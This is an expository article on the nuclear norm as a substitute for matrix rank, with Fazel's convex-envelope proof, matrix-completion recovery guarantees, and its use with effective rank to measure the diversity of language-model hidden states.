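# The nuclear norm as a substitute for matrix rank, and its use to measure the diversity of neural representations

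## Hidden-state matrices, singular values and rank

The nuclear norm measures the size of a matrix. It is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which are non-negative numbers that measure how far the matrix stretches space along its principal directions. The nuclear norm is used mainly in optimisation, as a substitute for rank. A matrix has low rank if its rows span few independent directions. Minimising rank directly is very hard, so people who want a low-rank matrix often minimise the nuclear norm instead. *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* (Recht, Fazel and Parrilo, 2007) proves that the two problems have the same solution under certain conditions.

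*Large Language Model Evaluation via Matrix Nuclear-Norm* (2024) uses the nuclear norm to evaluate language models. Li, Xia and colleagues form a matrix from the vectors that a model produces internally as it reads a text, then approximate the matrix's nuclear norm with little computation. They present the result, the Matrix Nuclear-Norm score, as a measure of how well a model compresses information.

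### From a text to a matrix

A language model first converts text into numbers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a lookup table assigns each token a vector of d numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the Llama family of models, every layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which handles each position separately (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*). Each block adds its output to the vector it received, and the vector keeps d entries through every layer.

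A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector that the layer outputs for that token. In the earliest layers, this vector contains little more than the token's identity, while in later layers it also contains information about the preceding tokens.

The hidden-state matrix X stacks the hidden states of one text, with one row for each of the L tokens and one column for each of the d hidden dimensions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) puts d at 4,096 in many contemporary models, so X contains about two million numbers for a text of 500 tokens. Every layer has its own X. Li and colleagues use the one just before the final step that turns vectors into predictions. Wei, Tan and colleagues (2024) use the same one for the related measure they built in *Diff-eRank*.

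### Singular values and the three norms

Multiplying every point of the unit circle by a 2 by 2 matrix turns the circle into an ellipse, possibly one flattened to a line segment or a point. The matrix's singular values are the lengths of the ellipse's half-axes. The same holds in higher dimensions, with a sphere in place of the circle and an ellipsoid in place of the ellipse.

The matrix A with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1, which are the largest and smallest factors by which it stretches a vector. It sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves the length of (1, −1) unchanged. It stretches vectors in all other directions by factors between 1 and 3. In general, the singular values of a square matrix A are the square roots of the eigenvalues of AᵀA, where Aᵀ is the transpose of A. In this example, those eigenvalues are 9 and 1.

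Singular values also describe how far the token vectors extend in different directions, which is a more useful interpretation for hidden states. Suppose each row of A is a token, represented as a point in a plane. For a given direction, we can measure each token's distance from the origin along it, square those distances and add them. The total is 4.5 + 4.5 = 9 along the diagonal through (1, 1) and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 along the other diagonal. The singular values are the square roots of these totals, 3 and 1. A large singular value means that the token vectors extend far in the corresponding direction, and a zero means that none of them has any component in that direction.

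Rank and the three common norms all come from the same list of numbers.

| Quantity | Definition | Value for A |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | how many singular values are not zero | 2 |
| Spectral norm | the largest singular value | 3 |
| Frobenius norm | the square root of the sum of squared singular values | √10 ≈ 3.16 |
| Nuclear norm | the sum of the singular values | 4 |

The Frobenius norm can be computed without the singular values. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here √(4 + 1 + 1 + 4) = √10.

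Recht and colleagues list a chain of inequalities that holds for any matrix of rank r: the spectral norm is at most the Frobenius norm, which is at most the nuclear norm, which is at most √r times the Frobenius norm, which is at most r times the spectral norm. For A, these values are 3, 3.16, 4, 4.47 and 6. The middle two inequalities bound the nuclear norm in terms of the Frobenius norm. For a fixed Frobenius norm, the nuclear norm is smallest when only one singular value is nonzero and largest when all the singular values are equal.

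### Centring and row scaling

Raw hidden states share a large offset from the origin, which distorts measurements based on their singular values. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports the size of this offset in OpenAI's GPT-2, using one average vector for each vocabulary item. The mean of these vectors lies 35 units from the origin at the start of the network and 379 at the end. At the last layer, a typical vector is only about 0.3 times as far from the mean as the mean is from the origin. The offset therefore accounts for roughly nine tenths of the vectors' squared length, and the largest singular value mostly reflects it. Centring removes the offset by subtracting the mean row of X from every row.

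A few rows can also be much longer than the rest, usually because of massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines these as single entries of a hidden state with a magnitude above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude in that state. They occur in a few fixed hidden dimensions and at a few tokens, typically including the first, and they persist through the middle layers before fading near the end.

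Massive activations are still common. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, studied them in six models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and found values of about 400 in one of the smallest, LLaMA-3.2-1B. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, showed that one giant row forces the largest singular value of the uncentred matrix X to be at least as large as that row's length. This is because the row counts with its full squared length along its own direction, and the other rows can only add to the total. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, a small open model, the largest singular value, the length of the first token's vector and the Frobenius norm of the whole matrix are nearly equal. X is then close to a rank-one matrix, and any summary of its singular values mainly describes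 that one token.

The standard remedy is row scaling, which divides each centred row by its length so that every token counts equally. Li et al. and Wei et al. both use it to produce the normalised hidden-state matrix.

Scaling also fixes the Frobenius norm. The squared entries in each of the L rows now sum to 1, so the norm is √L for every model and every text of that length, provided no row was exactly equal to the mean. *Unveiling Key Aspects of Fine-Tuning in Sentence Embeddings* (2024) gives an equivalent result, that for N rows of length one, the matrix of summed products divided by N has eigenvalues that add up to 1. In both forms the squared singular values have a fixed sum, and models can differ only in how that sum is divided among directions.

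Subtracting the mean of A's two tokens, (1.5, 1.5), leaves (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Scaled to length one, these become (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The singular values are now √2 and 0, so the rank has dropped to 1. The Frobenius norm is √2, as expected for L = 2. Centring removed the diagonal direction that dominated A, because it contained only the shared offset. Centred rows always sum to zero, so the last row follows from the others, and a normalised hidden-state matrix can have rank at most L − 1, or d if that is smaller.

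Row scaling does not fully correct for massive activations, because centring comes first and one enormous row shifts the mean towards itself. Suppose the first of 100 tokens has a vector 1,000 times as long as the others. The mean is then about ten times as long as an ordinary row. After the mean is subtracted, every ordinary row points almost exactly away from the first token's vector, and scaling the rows to length one does not change their directions. One direction still accounts for about 99% of the sum of squared singular values. The problem is mostly absent at the end of the network, where massive activations have faded, but it is likely in the middle layers, especially with short texts.

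### Why exact rank fails on measured data

Rank looks like the natural way to count the directions that a set of token vectors occupies. On measured data it is useless.

The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) has singular values 2 and 0, so its rank is 1. Changing the last entry to 1.001 makes the singular values about 2.0005 and 0.0005. This raises the rank to 2, the same as that of A, but raises the nuclear norm only from 2 to 2.001.

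This is the normal case. A square matrix falls short of full rank only if its determinant is exactly zero, and matrices of other shapes must satisfy similar exact equations, which random noise almost always breaks. Ubaru, Saad and Seghouane (2016), in *Fast estimation of approximate matrix ranks using spectral densities*, note that a low-rank matrix with small errors added generally has full rank, even though a low-rank matrix still approximates it well. Round-off in the computer's arithmetic also introduces errors, and Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, a work on image models, warn that these could change the computed rank dramatically. For a text with fewer tokens than the model has hidden dimensions, exact rank would nearly always be L − 1, which depends only on the length of the text.

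To avoid this problem, numerical software counts only the singular values above a threshold. A common rule, quoted by Garrido and colleagues, sets the threshold by multiplying the largest singular value by the longer side of the matrix and by a small constant, typically 10⁻⁷ for 32-bit numbers. For a matrix with 4,096 columns and fewer rows, the threshold is about 0.04% of the largest value. This rule handles round-off error but not the harder problem of deciding how small a singular value must be before its direction stops mattering. Ubaru and colleagues stress that a thresholded count is meaningful in practice only when a clear gap separates the relevant singular values from the noise. If the values decrease smoothly, a small change in the threshold changes the count, and a hidden-state matrix isn't guaranteed to have a gap.

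Even a reliable count of the rank would not show how large the singular values are. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) points out that a matrix of large rank may have only a few large singular values and a long tail of small ones. Measuring diversity therefore requires a graded measure that gives a weak direction a small weight, rather than the one or zero that rank gives it.

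The nuclear norm changes gradually when noise is added to a matrix, by at most the nuclear norm of the noise. This bound is weaker for large matrices, because the noise can have a thousand tiny singular values that add up to a large total.

### What "diversity" means

For hidden states, diversity means how many directions a text's token vectors occupy and how evenly they occupy them. Rank measures only the number of directions. For example, if a text has 16 tokens, the squared singular values of its normalised matrix sum to 16. The three cases below divide that total differently.

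| Singular values | Rank | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.98, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 4 | 4 | about 4.6 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Rank groups the second matrix with the third. The nuclear norm more accurately places it near the first, since almost all of its variation is along one line. Other graded measures work on the same principle. One is the effective rank, a soft count of directions based on entropy, which *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) describes as a measure of how uniform the singular values are.

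*ShiftRAG* (2026), a paper on document retrieval, uses "diversity" in this sense. It tracked token hidden states through the layers of four models, including Gemma2-9B and Mistral-7B. The vectors became more aligned with one another and concentrated in fewer effective directions, most clearly in the late layers. The paper argues that this makes it hard to keep the "token-level diversity" that retrieval needs.

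The diversity of a hidden-state matrix is measured for a single text, which the model need not have written. Li and colleagues ran much of their evaluation on existing material such as Wikipedia. The variety of a model's writing, by contrast, is judged by comparing texts, for example by asking for ten stories and seeing whether they differ. A model could produce the same story ten times, with token vectors that spread across hundreds of directions each time. Readers could confuse the two because Li and colleagues refer to "output diversity" in their introduction, but their formal treatment ties diversity to how effectively a model uses its latent representation space. Only the formal version matches what the score computes from hidden states.

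### The open questions

The nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, can stand in for rank, the number of nonzero singular values, because it is the closest convex function below rank, provided the matrices are restricted to a suitable set. It is not obvious how closely the nuclear norm agrees with matrix entropy, the older and slower measure that Li and colleagues set out to replace. Their score adds up the largest column lengths of the normalised matrix instead of using singular values. How much this shortcut and the discarded columns reduce accuracy still needs working out.

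The remaining questions are empirical: how much computing time the shortcut saves, whether the published scores separate better language models from worse ones, and whether more diversity is good. Researchers disagree on the last question. Garrido and colleagues found that image models with higher-rank representations tend to do better on later tasks, while Wei and colleagues treat a drop in effective rank during training as a good sign in a language model.

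## Why the sum of singular values stands in for rank

Optimisation researchers took up the nuclear norm to find a matrix of lowest rank among all those that fit some known facts. Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, give the example of a company with a table of film ratings, with one row per user and one column per film. Most entries are missing because users rate few films. If a few factors explain most people's tastes, the complete table has approximately low rank, and the lowest-rank table that agrees with the known ratings gives a reasonable guess at the missing ones.

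Rank also measures simplicity in statistics and engineering. A covariance matrix records how a set of measured quantities vary together, and its rank is the number of independent random variables needed to explain them. Fazel, Hindi and Boyd, in *Rank Minimization and Applications in System Theory*, write all such problems as minimising rank(X) over the matrices X in a convex set C. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its members. Linear equations and inequalities define convex sets.

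### Why minimising rank is hard

Minimizing the rank of X is easy when X only has to be close to a given matrix in spectral or Frobenius norm. The solution is to keep the given matrix's largest singular values and set the rest to zero. But Fazel and colleagues point out that even simple extra constraints, such as upper and lower bounds on X's entries, make the problem hard.

Minimising rank is NP-hard in general. An algorithm that solved every instance in polynomial time could be used to solve every problem in the class NP in polynomial time, and nobody has found one. Recht and colleagues derive the hardness from diagonal matrices. The rank of a diagonal matrix is the number of nonzero entries on its diagonal, so rank minimisation includes the problem of finding the vector with the fewest nonzero entries that satisfies some linear equations. That special case is NP-hard, so the general problem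 is too. The obvious method for vectors is to try every set of positions for the nonzero entries, but a vector with 100 entries, ten of them nonzero, has about 17 trillion such sets. For general matrices, Recht and colleagues report that all known exact algorithms take time at least doubly exponential in the size of the matrix.

The usual optimization shortcuts fail because rank is not a convex function. A function is convex if its value at any point between two others is at most the corresponding weighted average of its values at those two. The diagonal matrices diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) both have rank 1, but their midpoint, diag(0.5, 0.5), has rank 2. Rank also provides little information about which direction to search in, because nearly every matrix has full rank and a small step in any direction usually leaves the rank unchanged.

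### Replacing a count with a sum

People who look for vectors with few nonzero entries had already avoided this problem by adding up the absolute values of the entries instead of counting the nonzero ones.

The equation x + 2y = 2 has many solutions. The one with the smallest sum of absolute values is (0, 1), which has one nonzero entry. The one with the smallest sum of squares is (0.4, 0.8), which has two. The points where |x| + |y| is at most some number form a diamond with its corners on the axes. As that number grows, the diamond first touches the line at a corner, where one coordinate is zero. The points where x² + y² is at most some number form a disk, which has no corners and first touches the line at a point where neither coordinate is zero.

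The nuclear norm applies the same idea to singular values by adding them up, whereas rank counts the nonzero ones. For a diagonal matrix, this sum equals the sum of the absolute values of the diagonal entries. The set of matrices with nuclear norm at most 1 replaces the diamond. Candès and Recht (2012), in a later version of *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, describe this set as the convex hull of the rank-one matrices with Frobenius norm 1, meaning that every matrix in it is a weighted average of such rank-one matrices. The "corners" of the set are rank-one matrices, so when the set expands until it meets the constraints, it tends to meet them at a matrix of low rank.

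The nuclear norm is also convex. For a matrix X, it equals the largest value of ⟨Y, X⟩ over all matrices Y with spectral norm at most 1, where ⟨Y, X⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Each Y gives a linear function of X, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. Any local minimum of a convex function over a convex set is a global minimum, so a search that reaches a local minimum has found the lowest possible value.

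Fazel, Hindi and Boyd (2001), in *A Rank Minimization Heuristic with Application to Minimum Order System Approximation*, showed how to run the search on existing software by rewriting the problem as a semidefinite program, a standard kind of convex problem. This works whenever the constraints have a suitable form. They tested the method on a simulated system with two inputs, two outputs and order 8, where order is the number of internal variables the system needs. They obtained an approximation of order 6 when they allowed an error of up to 0.05 at each of 128 frequencies, on a scale where the system's largest response was 1.

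Minimising the nuclear norm gives the lowest-rank matrix only under certain conditions, as two small examples show. Suppose we know three entries of a 2 by 2 matrix and want to fill in the fourth, t. If the rows are (1, 1) and (1, t), the nuclear norm is smallest at t = 1, where it equals 2. This is also the only value that gives rank 1. If the rows are (1, 2) and (2, t), only t = 4 gives rank 1, and the nuclear norm there is 5. But the nuclear norm is smallest at t = 1, where it equals 4. Minimising it therefore gives the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), which has rank 2 and is the matrix A of the previous section with its rows swapped.

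### Fazel's theorem

For matrices whose singular values are all at most 1, many convex functions lie below rank, including the constant zero. The nuclear norm is used because it is the highest of them.

The convex envelope of a function f on a convex set C is the largest convex function that is nowhere greater than f on C. On the set of matrices with spectral norm at most 1, the convex envelope of rank is the nuclear norm. Dividing a matrix by M does not change its rank, so on the set with spectral norm at most M, the convex envelope is the nuclear norm divided by M. Maryam Fazel's 2002 thesis, *Matrix Rank Minimization with Applications*, uses this property to justify substituting the nuclear norm for rank, and the 2001 paper contains a full proof.

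A 1 by 1 matrix is a number x, and its rank is 0 if x = 0 and 1 otherwise. The convex envelope of the rank between −M and M, meaning the highest convex function that never exceeds it there, is |x|/M. This function is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = ±M, and it gets flatter as M grows. With no bound on x, the envelope is zero, because a convex function on the whole line that never exceeds 1 must be constant, and it can't be above 0 at x = 0. The same happens for larger matrices, so the theorem needs the bound on the spectral norm.

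### The proof

Fazel and colleagues take the convex conjugate of rank twice. The conjugate of a function f on a set C assigns a number to every matrix Y:

f\*(Y) = the maximum, over X in C, of ⟨Y, X⟩ − f(X).

For a fixed Y, ⟨Y, X⟩ is a linear function of X, and f\*(Y) is the amount we must subtract from it so that it lies nowhere above f on C. Taking the conjugate again gives

f\*\*(Z) = the maximum, over Y, of ⟨Z, Y⟩ − f\*(Y).

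The value f\*\*(Z) is the highest that any of the lowered linear functions reaches at Z. The function f\*\* is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions, and it lies below f. By a basic result of convex analysis, no convex function below f is higher, under technical conditions that hold here. So f\*\* is the convex envelope of f, and we only have to compute it.

Let f be rank, let C be the matrices with spectral norm at most 1, and write σᵢ(Y) for the i-th largest singular value of Y. Von Neumann's trace theorem gives an upper limit for the product:

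⟨Y, X⟩ ≤ σ₁(Y)σ₁(X) + σ₂(Y)σ₂(X) + …

The two sides are equal if X and Y have matching singular vectors. The singular vectors of X don't affect its rank, so the best X has those of Y. Suppose that this X has rank r. Its singular values are at most 1, so the best choice makes r of them equal to 1, and ⟨Y, X⟩ − rank(X) becomes

(σ₁(Y) − 1) + (σ₂(Y) − 1) + … + (σᵣ(Y) − 1).

The terms get smaller along the list, so the best r includes all the positive ones and stops there:

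f\*(Y) = the sum over i of max(σᵢ(Y) − 1, 0).

For the second conjugate, the trace theorem again lets us match singular vectors, this time those of Y and Z. That leaves

f\*\*(Z) = the maximum, over Y, of the sum over i of σᵢ(Z)σᵢ(Y) − max(σᵢ(Y) − 1, 0).

We can maximise each term separately. Write z for σᵢ(Z), which is at most 1, and s for σᵢ(Y), which we choose. As s goes from 0 to 1, the term equals zs and rises to z. Beyond s = 1 it equals zs − (s − 1), whose slope z − 1 is at most 0, so the maximum is z, reached at s = 1. Adding these maxima gives σ₁(Z) + σ₂(Z) + …, the nuclear norm of Z. If Z had a singular value above 1, the slope would stay positive and the term would grow without bound, so the result holds only when the spectral norm of Z is at most 1.

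Le (2012), in *Confexifying the Counting Function on Rp for Convexifying the Rank Function*, instead starts with vectors. The paper finds the convex envelope of the number of nonzero entries, then uses a result of A. Lewis to extend the result to matrices.

### When the substitute finds the right matrix

The theorem gives bounds on the lowest possible rank. Let X₀ be a lowest-rank solution of some linear equations, let M be its spectral norm, and let X\* be the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. Recht and colleagues derive

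‖X\*‖\* / M ≤ rank(X₀) ≤ rank(X\*),

where ‖X\*‖\* is the nuclear norm of X\*. In the example that failed, X₀ has spectral norm 5, and X\* has nuclear norm 4 and rank 2. The bounds are 0.8 and 2, and the true answer is 1. The lower bound requires M, or at least a number that M can't exceed, and someone who doesn't yet have X₀ has to get that from elsewhere. If the constraints leave the matrices unbounded, there may be no such number.

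Bounds like these don't guarantee that X\* and X₀ are the same matrix. Recht and colleagues gave the first general condition under which they are. Suppose that we take p linear measurements of an unknown m by n matrix X₀ of rank r. Write 𝒜(X) for the list of p measurements of a matrix X. The restricted isometry constant δᵣ is the smallest number for which

(1 − δᵣ)‖X‖F ≤ ‖𝒜(X)‖ ≤ (1 + δᵣ)‖X‖F

holds for every matrix X of rank at most r. Here ‖X‖F is the Frobenius norm and ‖𝒜(X)‖ is the length of the list as a vector. A small δᵣ means that measuring a low-rank matrix roughly preserves its size.

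If δ₂ᵣ is below 1, then X₀ is the only matrix of rank at most r that fits the measurements. The difference between two such matrices would have rank at most 2r, and its measurements would all be zero. The left-hand inequality allows this only if the difference is itself zero. Rank minimisation therefore has a unique answer, but this doesn't guarantee that minimising the nuclear norm finds it. Recht and colleagues show that minimising the nuclear norm recovers X₀ exactly if δ₅ᵣ is below 1/10.

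The 5r comes from how the proof splits the error R = X\* − X₀ into a part R₀ of rank at most 2r and a remainder whose rows and columns are orthogonal to those of X₀. Nuclear norms add when rows and columns are orthogonal, so adding the remainder to X₀ raises the nuclear norm by the remainder's full nuclear norm. Only R₀ can offset that increase. Since the nuclear norm of X\* is no larger than that of X₀, the remainder's nuclear norm can't be larger than that of R₀. The proof then splits the remainder into pieces of rank at most 3r, starting with the largest singular values. The sum of R₀ and the first piece has rank at most 5r, so its measurements are nearly as large as the sum itself. The later pieces are too small to cancel those measurements. But X\* and X₀ both fit the data, so the measurements of R must all be zero, which is possible only if R is zero.

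Recht and colleagues admit that checking the condition for a particular set of measurements is at least as hard as minimising rank. But they show that random measurements satisfy it with very high probability once the number of measurements, p, exceeds a constant times r(m + n)log(mn). *Accurate low-rank matrix recovery from a small number of linear measurements* (2009) removed the logarithm for certain kinds of measurement, so that a small multiple of r(m + n − r) is enough. That is close to the minimum, because a rank-r matrix has r(m + n − r) free parameters. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank 10 has a million entries but only 19,900 free parameters. The constraints in control engineering, where much of this work started, are usually not random, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

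### Filling in missing entries

The guarantee doesn't cover film ratings either. Each random measurement combines all the entries of a matrix, while each rating reveals only one and gives no information about the others. A matrix with a single nonzero entry has rank 1, but if that entry is missing, all the measurements are zero, so the restricted isometry condition fails.

Candès and Recht use the same matrix to show that no method can recover every low-rank matrix from a sample of its entries. Even someone who sees 90% of the entries, chosen at random, will see only zeros one time in ten. To exclude such cases, they require incoherence, which means that the singular vectors must spread over many rows and columns. They measure this with a coherence number, which runs from 1 for evenly spread vectors to n/r when a row or column direction lines up with a single coordinate.

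For n by n matrices of rank r with randomly oriented singular vectors, they proved that minimising the nuclear norm recovers every missing entry, with high probability, from

m ≥ C n^1.2 r log n

randomly placed entries, where C is a constant. This holds for ranks up to n^0.2. For larger ranks the exponent rises from 1.2 to 1.25. They also extended the result to any matrix that is incoherent enough.

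Later work reduced the number of entries needed. *The Power of Convex Relaxation* (Candès and Tao, 2009) showed that any method needs on the order of nr log n entries, and that minimizing the nuclear norm works with nr times a power of log n if the matrix satisfies a stronger form of incoherence. *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion* (Recht, 2009) gave a short proof that lowered the power to two.

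These bounds describe how the required number of entries grows, and they can be uninformative for a matrix of ordinary size. Candès and Recht put the constant in Recht's bound at no more than 64. For the 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank 10, 64nr log² n is about 30 million, which is 30 times the number of entries in the matrix. But the same article cites experiments in which the nuclear norm recovered very large matrices from only three to five times as many entries as there are free parameters. For the matrix above, that would be 6 to 10% of its entries.

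Real data contain noise, and a real matrix is only approximately low-rank. *Guaranteed Minimum Rank Approximation from Linear Observations by Nuclear Norm Minimization* (Lee and Bresler, 2018) covers both problems for general linear measurements. Under a restricted isometry condition, the recovery error is at most K₀ times the distance from the true matrix to the nearest matrix of rank r, plus K₁ times a bound on the noise. The error is therefore small when both the distance and the noise are small. In the ideal case where the isometry constant is zero, K₀ is about 3.3 and K₁ is about 5.3.

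The nuclear norm is not always the best convex substitute for rank, even where the theorem applies. People with noisy data often minimise rank plus a penalty for misfit, and *Convex envelopes for fixed rank approximation* (2016) points out that replacing rank with the nuclear norm is then not optimal. This is because the convex envelope of a sum can be higher than the sum of the convex envelopes. Suppose a single number x should have low rank and be close to 2. Rank plus half the squared misfit is smallest at x = 2. Replacing rank with |x| moves the minimum to x = 1, because |x| increases with the size of x, while rank is the same for every nonzero x.

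Waldspurger (2021) writes in *Lecture notes on non-convex algorithms for low-rank matrix recovery* that convex methods, which include nuclear norm minimisation, generally recover the right matrix but often take too much computation to be practical. Many people therefore write X as a product of two thin matrices and search over those. If the two matrices are wide enough, minimising the sum of their squared entries is equivalent to minimising the nuclear norm. The new problem has far fewer variables but is not convex. Candès and Recht describe this approach as one of the foundations of the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings.

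### Where rank and the sum disagree

Even with these results, a matrix with a larger nuclear norm can have a smaller rank, because the theorem makes the nuclear norm only a lower bound on rank. The table gives four sets of singular values, all inside the unit ball where the theorem holds.

| Singular values | Rank | Nuclear norm | Nuclear norm ÷ largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
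| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 0.1, 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A matrix with singular values (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a higher rank than one with singular values (1, 1, 0), but a lower nuclear norm. No other convex function that never exceeds rank could fix this. The first matrix is the midpoint between the zero matrix, which has rank 0, and a matrix with singular values (1, 1, 1), which has rank 3. Such a function can therefore be at most 1.5 at the midpoint, and the nuclear norm already equals 1.5 there. Inside the unit ball, the nuclear norm equals rank only if every singular value is 0 or 1, and each singular value strictly between 0 and 1 adds to the gap.

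Scale causes the disagreement in this case. Doubling a matrix doubles its nuclear norm but doesn't change its rank, so the nuclear norm of the matrix with singular values (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) goes from 1.5 to 3. An optimiser can therefore lower the nuclear norm by shrinking all the singular values instead of removing any. Dividing by the largest singular value removes the effect of scale and puts the first two rows of the table in the right order. The ratio is still a lower bound on rank, but it is not convex, so it loses the property that made the sum useful for optimisation. It is also lower for (1, 0.1, 0.1) than for (1, 1, 0), at 1.2 against 2, even though the first matrix has the higher rank. This is an error if the goal is to count directions, but not if weak directions should count for little.

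In their tutorial, Fazel and colleagues propose a different substitute, the logarithm of the determinant of X + δI, where I is the identity matrix and δ is a small positive number. The logarithm rises steeply near zero and flattens for large values, so this substitute is closer in shape to rank than the nuclear norm is, and it penalises size less. Like rank, it isn't convex, so their algorithm finds a local minimum. The algorithm's first step is the same as minimising the nuclear norm.

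For hidden states, row scaling removes most of the problem. It fixes the Frobenius norm at √L, so no model can raise its nuclear norm by making its vectors longer. But normalised hidden-state matrices always lie outside the unit ball, because their squared singular values sum to L and at most L − 1 of them are nonzero, so the largest must exceed 1. The theorem with M = √L still gives a valid but weak bound. For the earlier example of 16 tokens with singular values (2, 2, 2, 2), the nuclear norm is 8, and dividing by 4 gives a lower bound of 2 on a rank of 4. The inequality between the nuclear and Frobenius norms gives a stronger bound, that rank is at least the squared nuclear norm divided by L, which here is 64/16 = 4.

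### Minimising, maximising and measuring

All the guarantees so far concern minimising the nuclear norm over a convex set of candidates. People also use the norm in two other ways that the theory supports much less.

Some researchers maximise the nuclear norm, for example of a classifier's output matrix, to make its predictions more varied. If the spectral norm stays below M, the rank is at least the nuclear norm divided by M, so raising the nuclear norm raises this lower bound. But maximising a convex function is not a convex problem, and a search can end at a local maximum. For example, a search for the maximum of |x| on the interval from −1 to 2 that starts at −0.5 will climb to −1 and stop, although the value at 2 is twice as high. Fazel and colleagues similarly warn that an older method for low-rank problems, which also maximises a convex function, may not find a global optimum and that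 its answers depend heavily on where the search starts.

The convex envelope is also the wrong relaxation for maximising rank, which calls for the smallest concave function that is never below rank. On the unit ball, that function is constant and equal to full rank, because every matrix in the ball is the midpoint of two full-rank matrices in the ball. For example, the zero matrix is the midpoint of I and −I. Maximising rank is usually trivial, since a tiny random change to a matrix is almost certain to give it full rank. People who maximise the nuclear norm want many *large* singular values, which is a sensible aim, but Fazel's theorem doesn't justify it.

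A score for a language model uses the nuclear norm to measure one fixed matrix, the hidden states the model produced when it read the text. The NP-hardness of minimizing rank is irrelevant here, because it concerns finding a low-rank matrix among many candidates. Standard software can compute the singular values of a given matrix in polynomial time. We can then count those above a threshold, add them up or take their entropy with almost no further computation. Convexity helps with none of these steps, so the fact that the nuclear norm is the convex envelope of rank is not a reason to use it as a score.

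A better reason is that the nuclear norm, unlike exact rank, is stable under noise. Noise changes it by at most the nuclear norm of the noise itself. Suppose noise changes the normalised matrix of a 500-token text by 1% in Frobenius norm. The matrix has a Frobenius norm of √500, about 22.4, so the noise has a Frobenius norm of about 0.22. The noise has at most 500 nonzero singular values, so its nuclear norm is at most √500 times 0.22, or about 5. The nuclear norm of the text's matrix is between about 22 and 500, so the error is at most about 1% near the top of that range and 22% near the bottom. The same noise could raise the exact rank from 10 to 500.

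This is a good reason to prefer the nuclear norm to exact rank, but not to other graded measures. The spectral norm is even more stable, since it changes by at most the largest singular value of the noise, but it ignores every direction except the strongest. Effective rank, the soft count based on entropy, accounts for all directions and also changes gradually when noise is small.

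## How the nuclear norm relates to matrix entropy and effective rank

The nuclear norm of a normalised hidden-state matrix is a form of entropy. Its square divided by the number of tokens, L, is a soft count of directions, and this count belongs to the same family of measures as effective rank. The nuclear norm gives more weight to weak directions than effective rank does, so the two measures can order the same pair of matrices differently.

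### Entropy of the squared singular values

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a list of shares divides a whole. The shares must be non-negative and add up to 1. The squared singular values of a normalised hidden-state matrix add up to L, so dividing each by L gives suitable shares:

λᵢ = σᵢ² / L.

The share λᵢ is the fraction of the token vectors' total squared length, or variance, that lies along direction i. These shares are also the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix that Wei and colleagues use. That matrix is the transpose of the normalised matrix times the matrix itself, divided by L. Matrix entropy is the Shannon entropy of its eigenvalues:

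H = −(λ₁ log λ₁ + λ₂ log λ₂ + …).

H is 0 if one direction has all the variance, and log r if r directions share it equally. The exponential of H is the covariance effective rank. It is 1 in the first case and r in the second, which makes it easier to interpret than H.

Two of the earlier matrices for a text of 16 tokens both have rank 4 but differ in covariance effective rank. The one with singular values (2, 2, 2, 2) has four shares of 0.25, so its covariance effective rank is 4. The one with singular values (3.98, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) has one share of about 0.9925 and three of about 0.0025, so its covariance effective rank is only 1.05.

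An effective rank of 2 means that the variance is as spread out as it would be over two equal directions, but the data need not lie in a plane. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, gives the example of an ellipsoid that extends along three axes of unequal length and has exactly two effective dimensions. Del Giudice also points out that such measures don't separate signal from noise, so noise usually raises them.

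### Entropy of the singular values themselves

Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, introduced effective rank with different shares. They divided each singular value by the sum of the singular values, without squaring:

pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …).

Their effective rank is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of these shares. It lies between 1 and the true rank, and multiplying the matrix by a constant doesn't change it. Garrido and colleagues apply the same formula to a matrix with one row per image and call the result RankMe.

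Not squaring the singular values makes their shares more even, so RankMe is never lower than the covariance effective rank of the same matrix. For the singular values (3.98, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), RankMe is 1.70 and the covariance effective rank is 1.05. The two are easy to confuse because both come from Roy and Vetterli's formula, which gives RankMe when applied to the hidden-state matrix and the covariance effective rank when applied to the covariance matrix, whose singular values are the λᵢ.

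In code, the difference can be a single square root. In *KV-CoRE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how far one could compress the key and value vectors that a language model stores while it generates text. They computed the eigenvalues of the matrix of summed products, took square roots to get the singular values, and then computed the entropy of those values. Without the square roots, they would have measured the entropy of the squared singular values.

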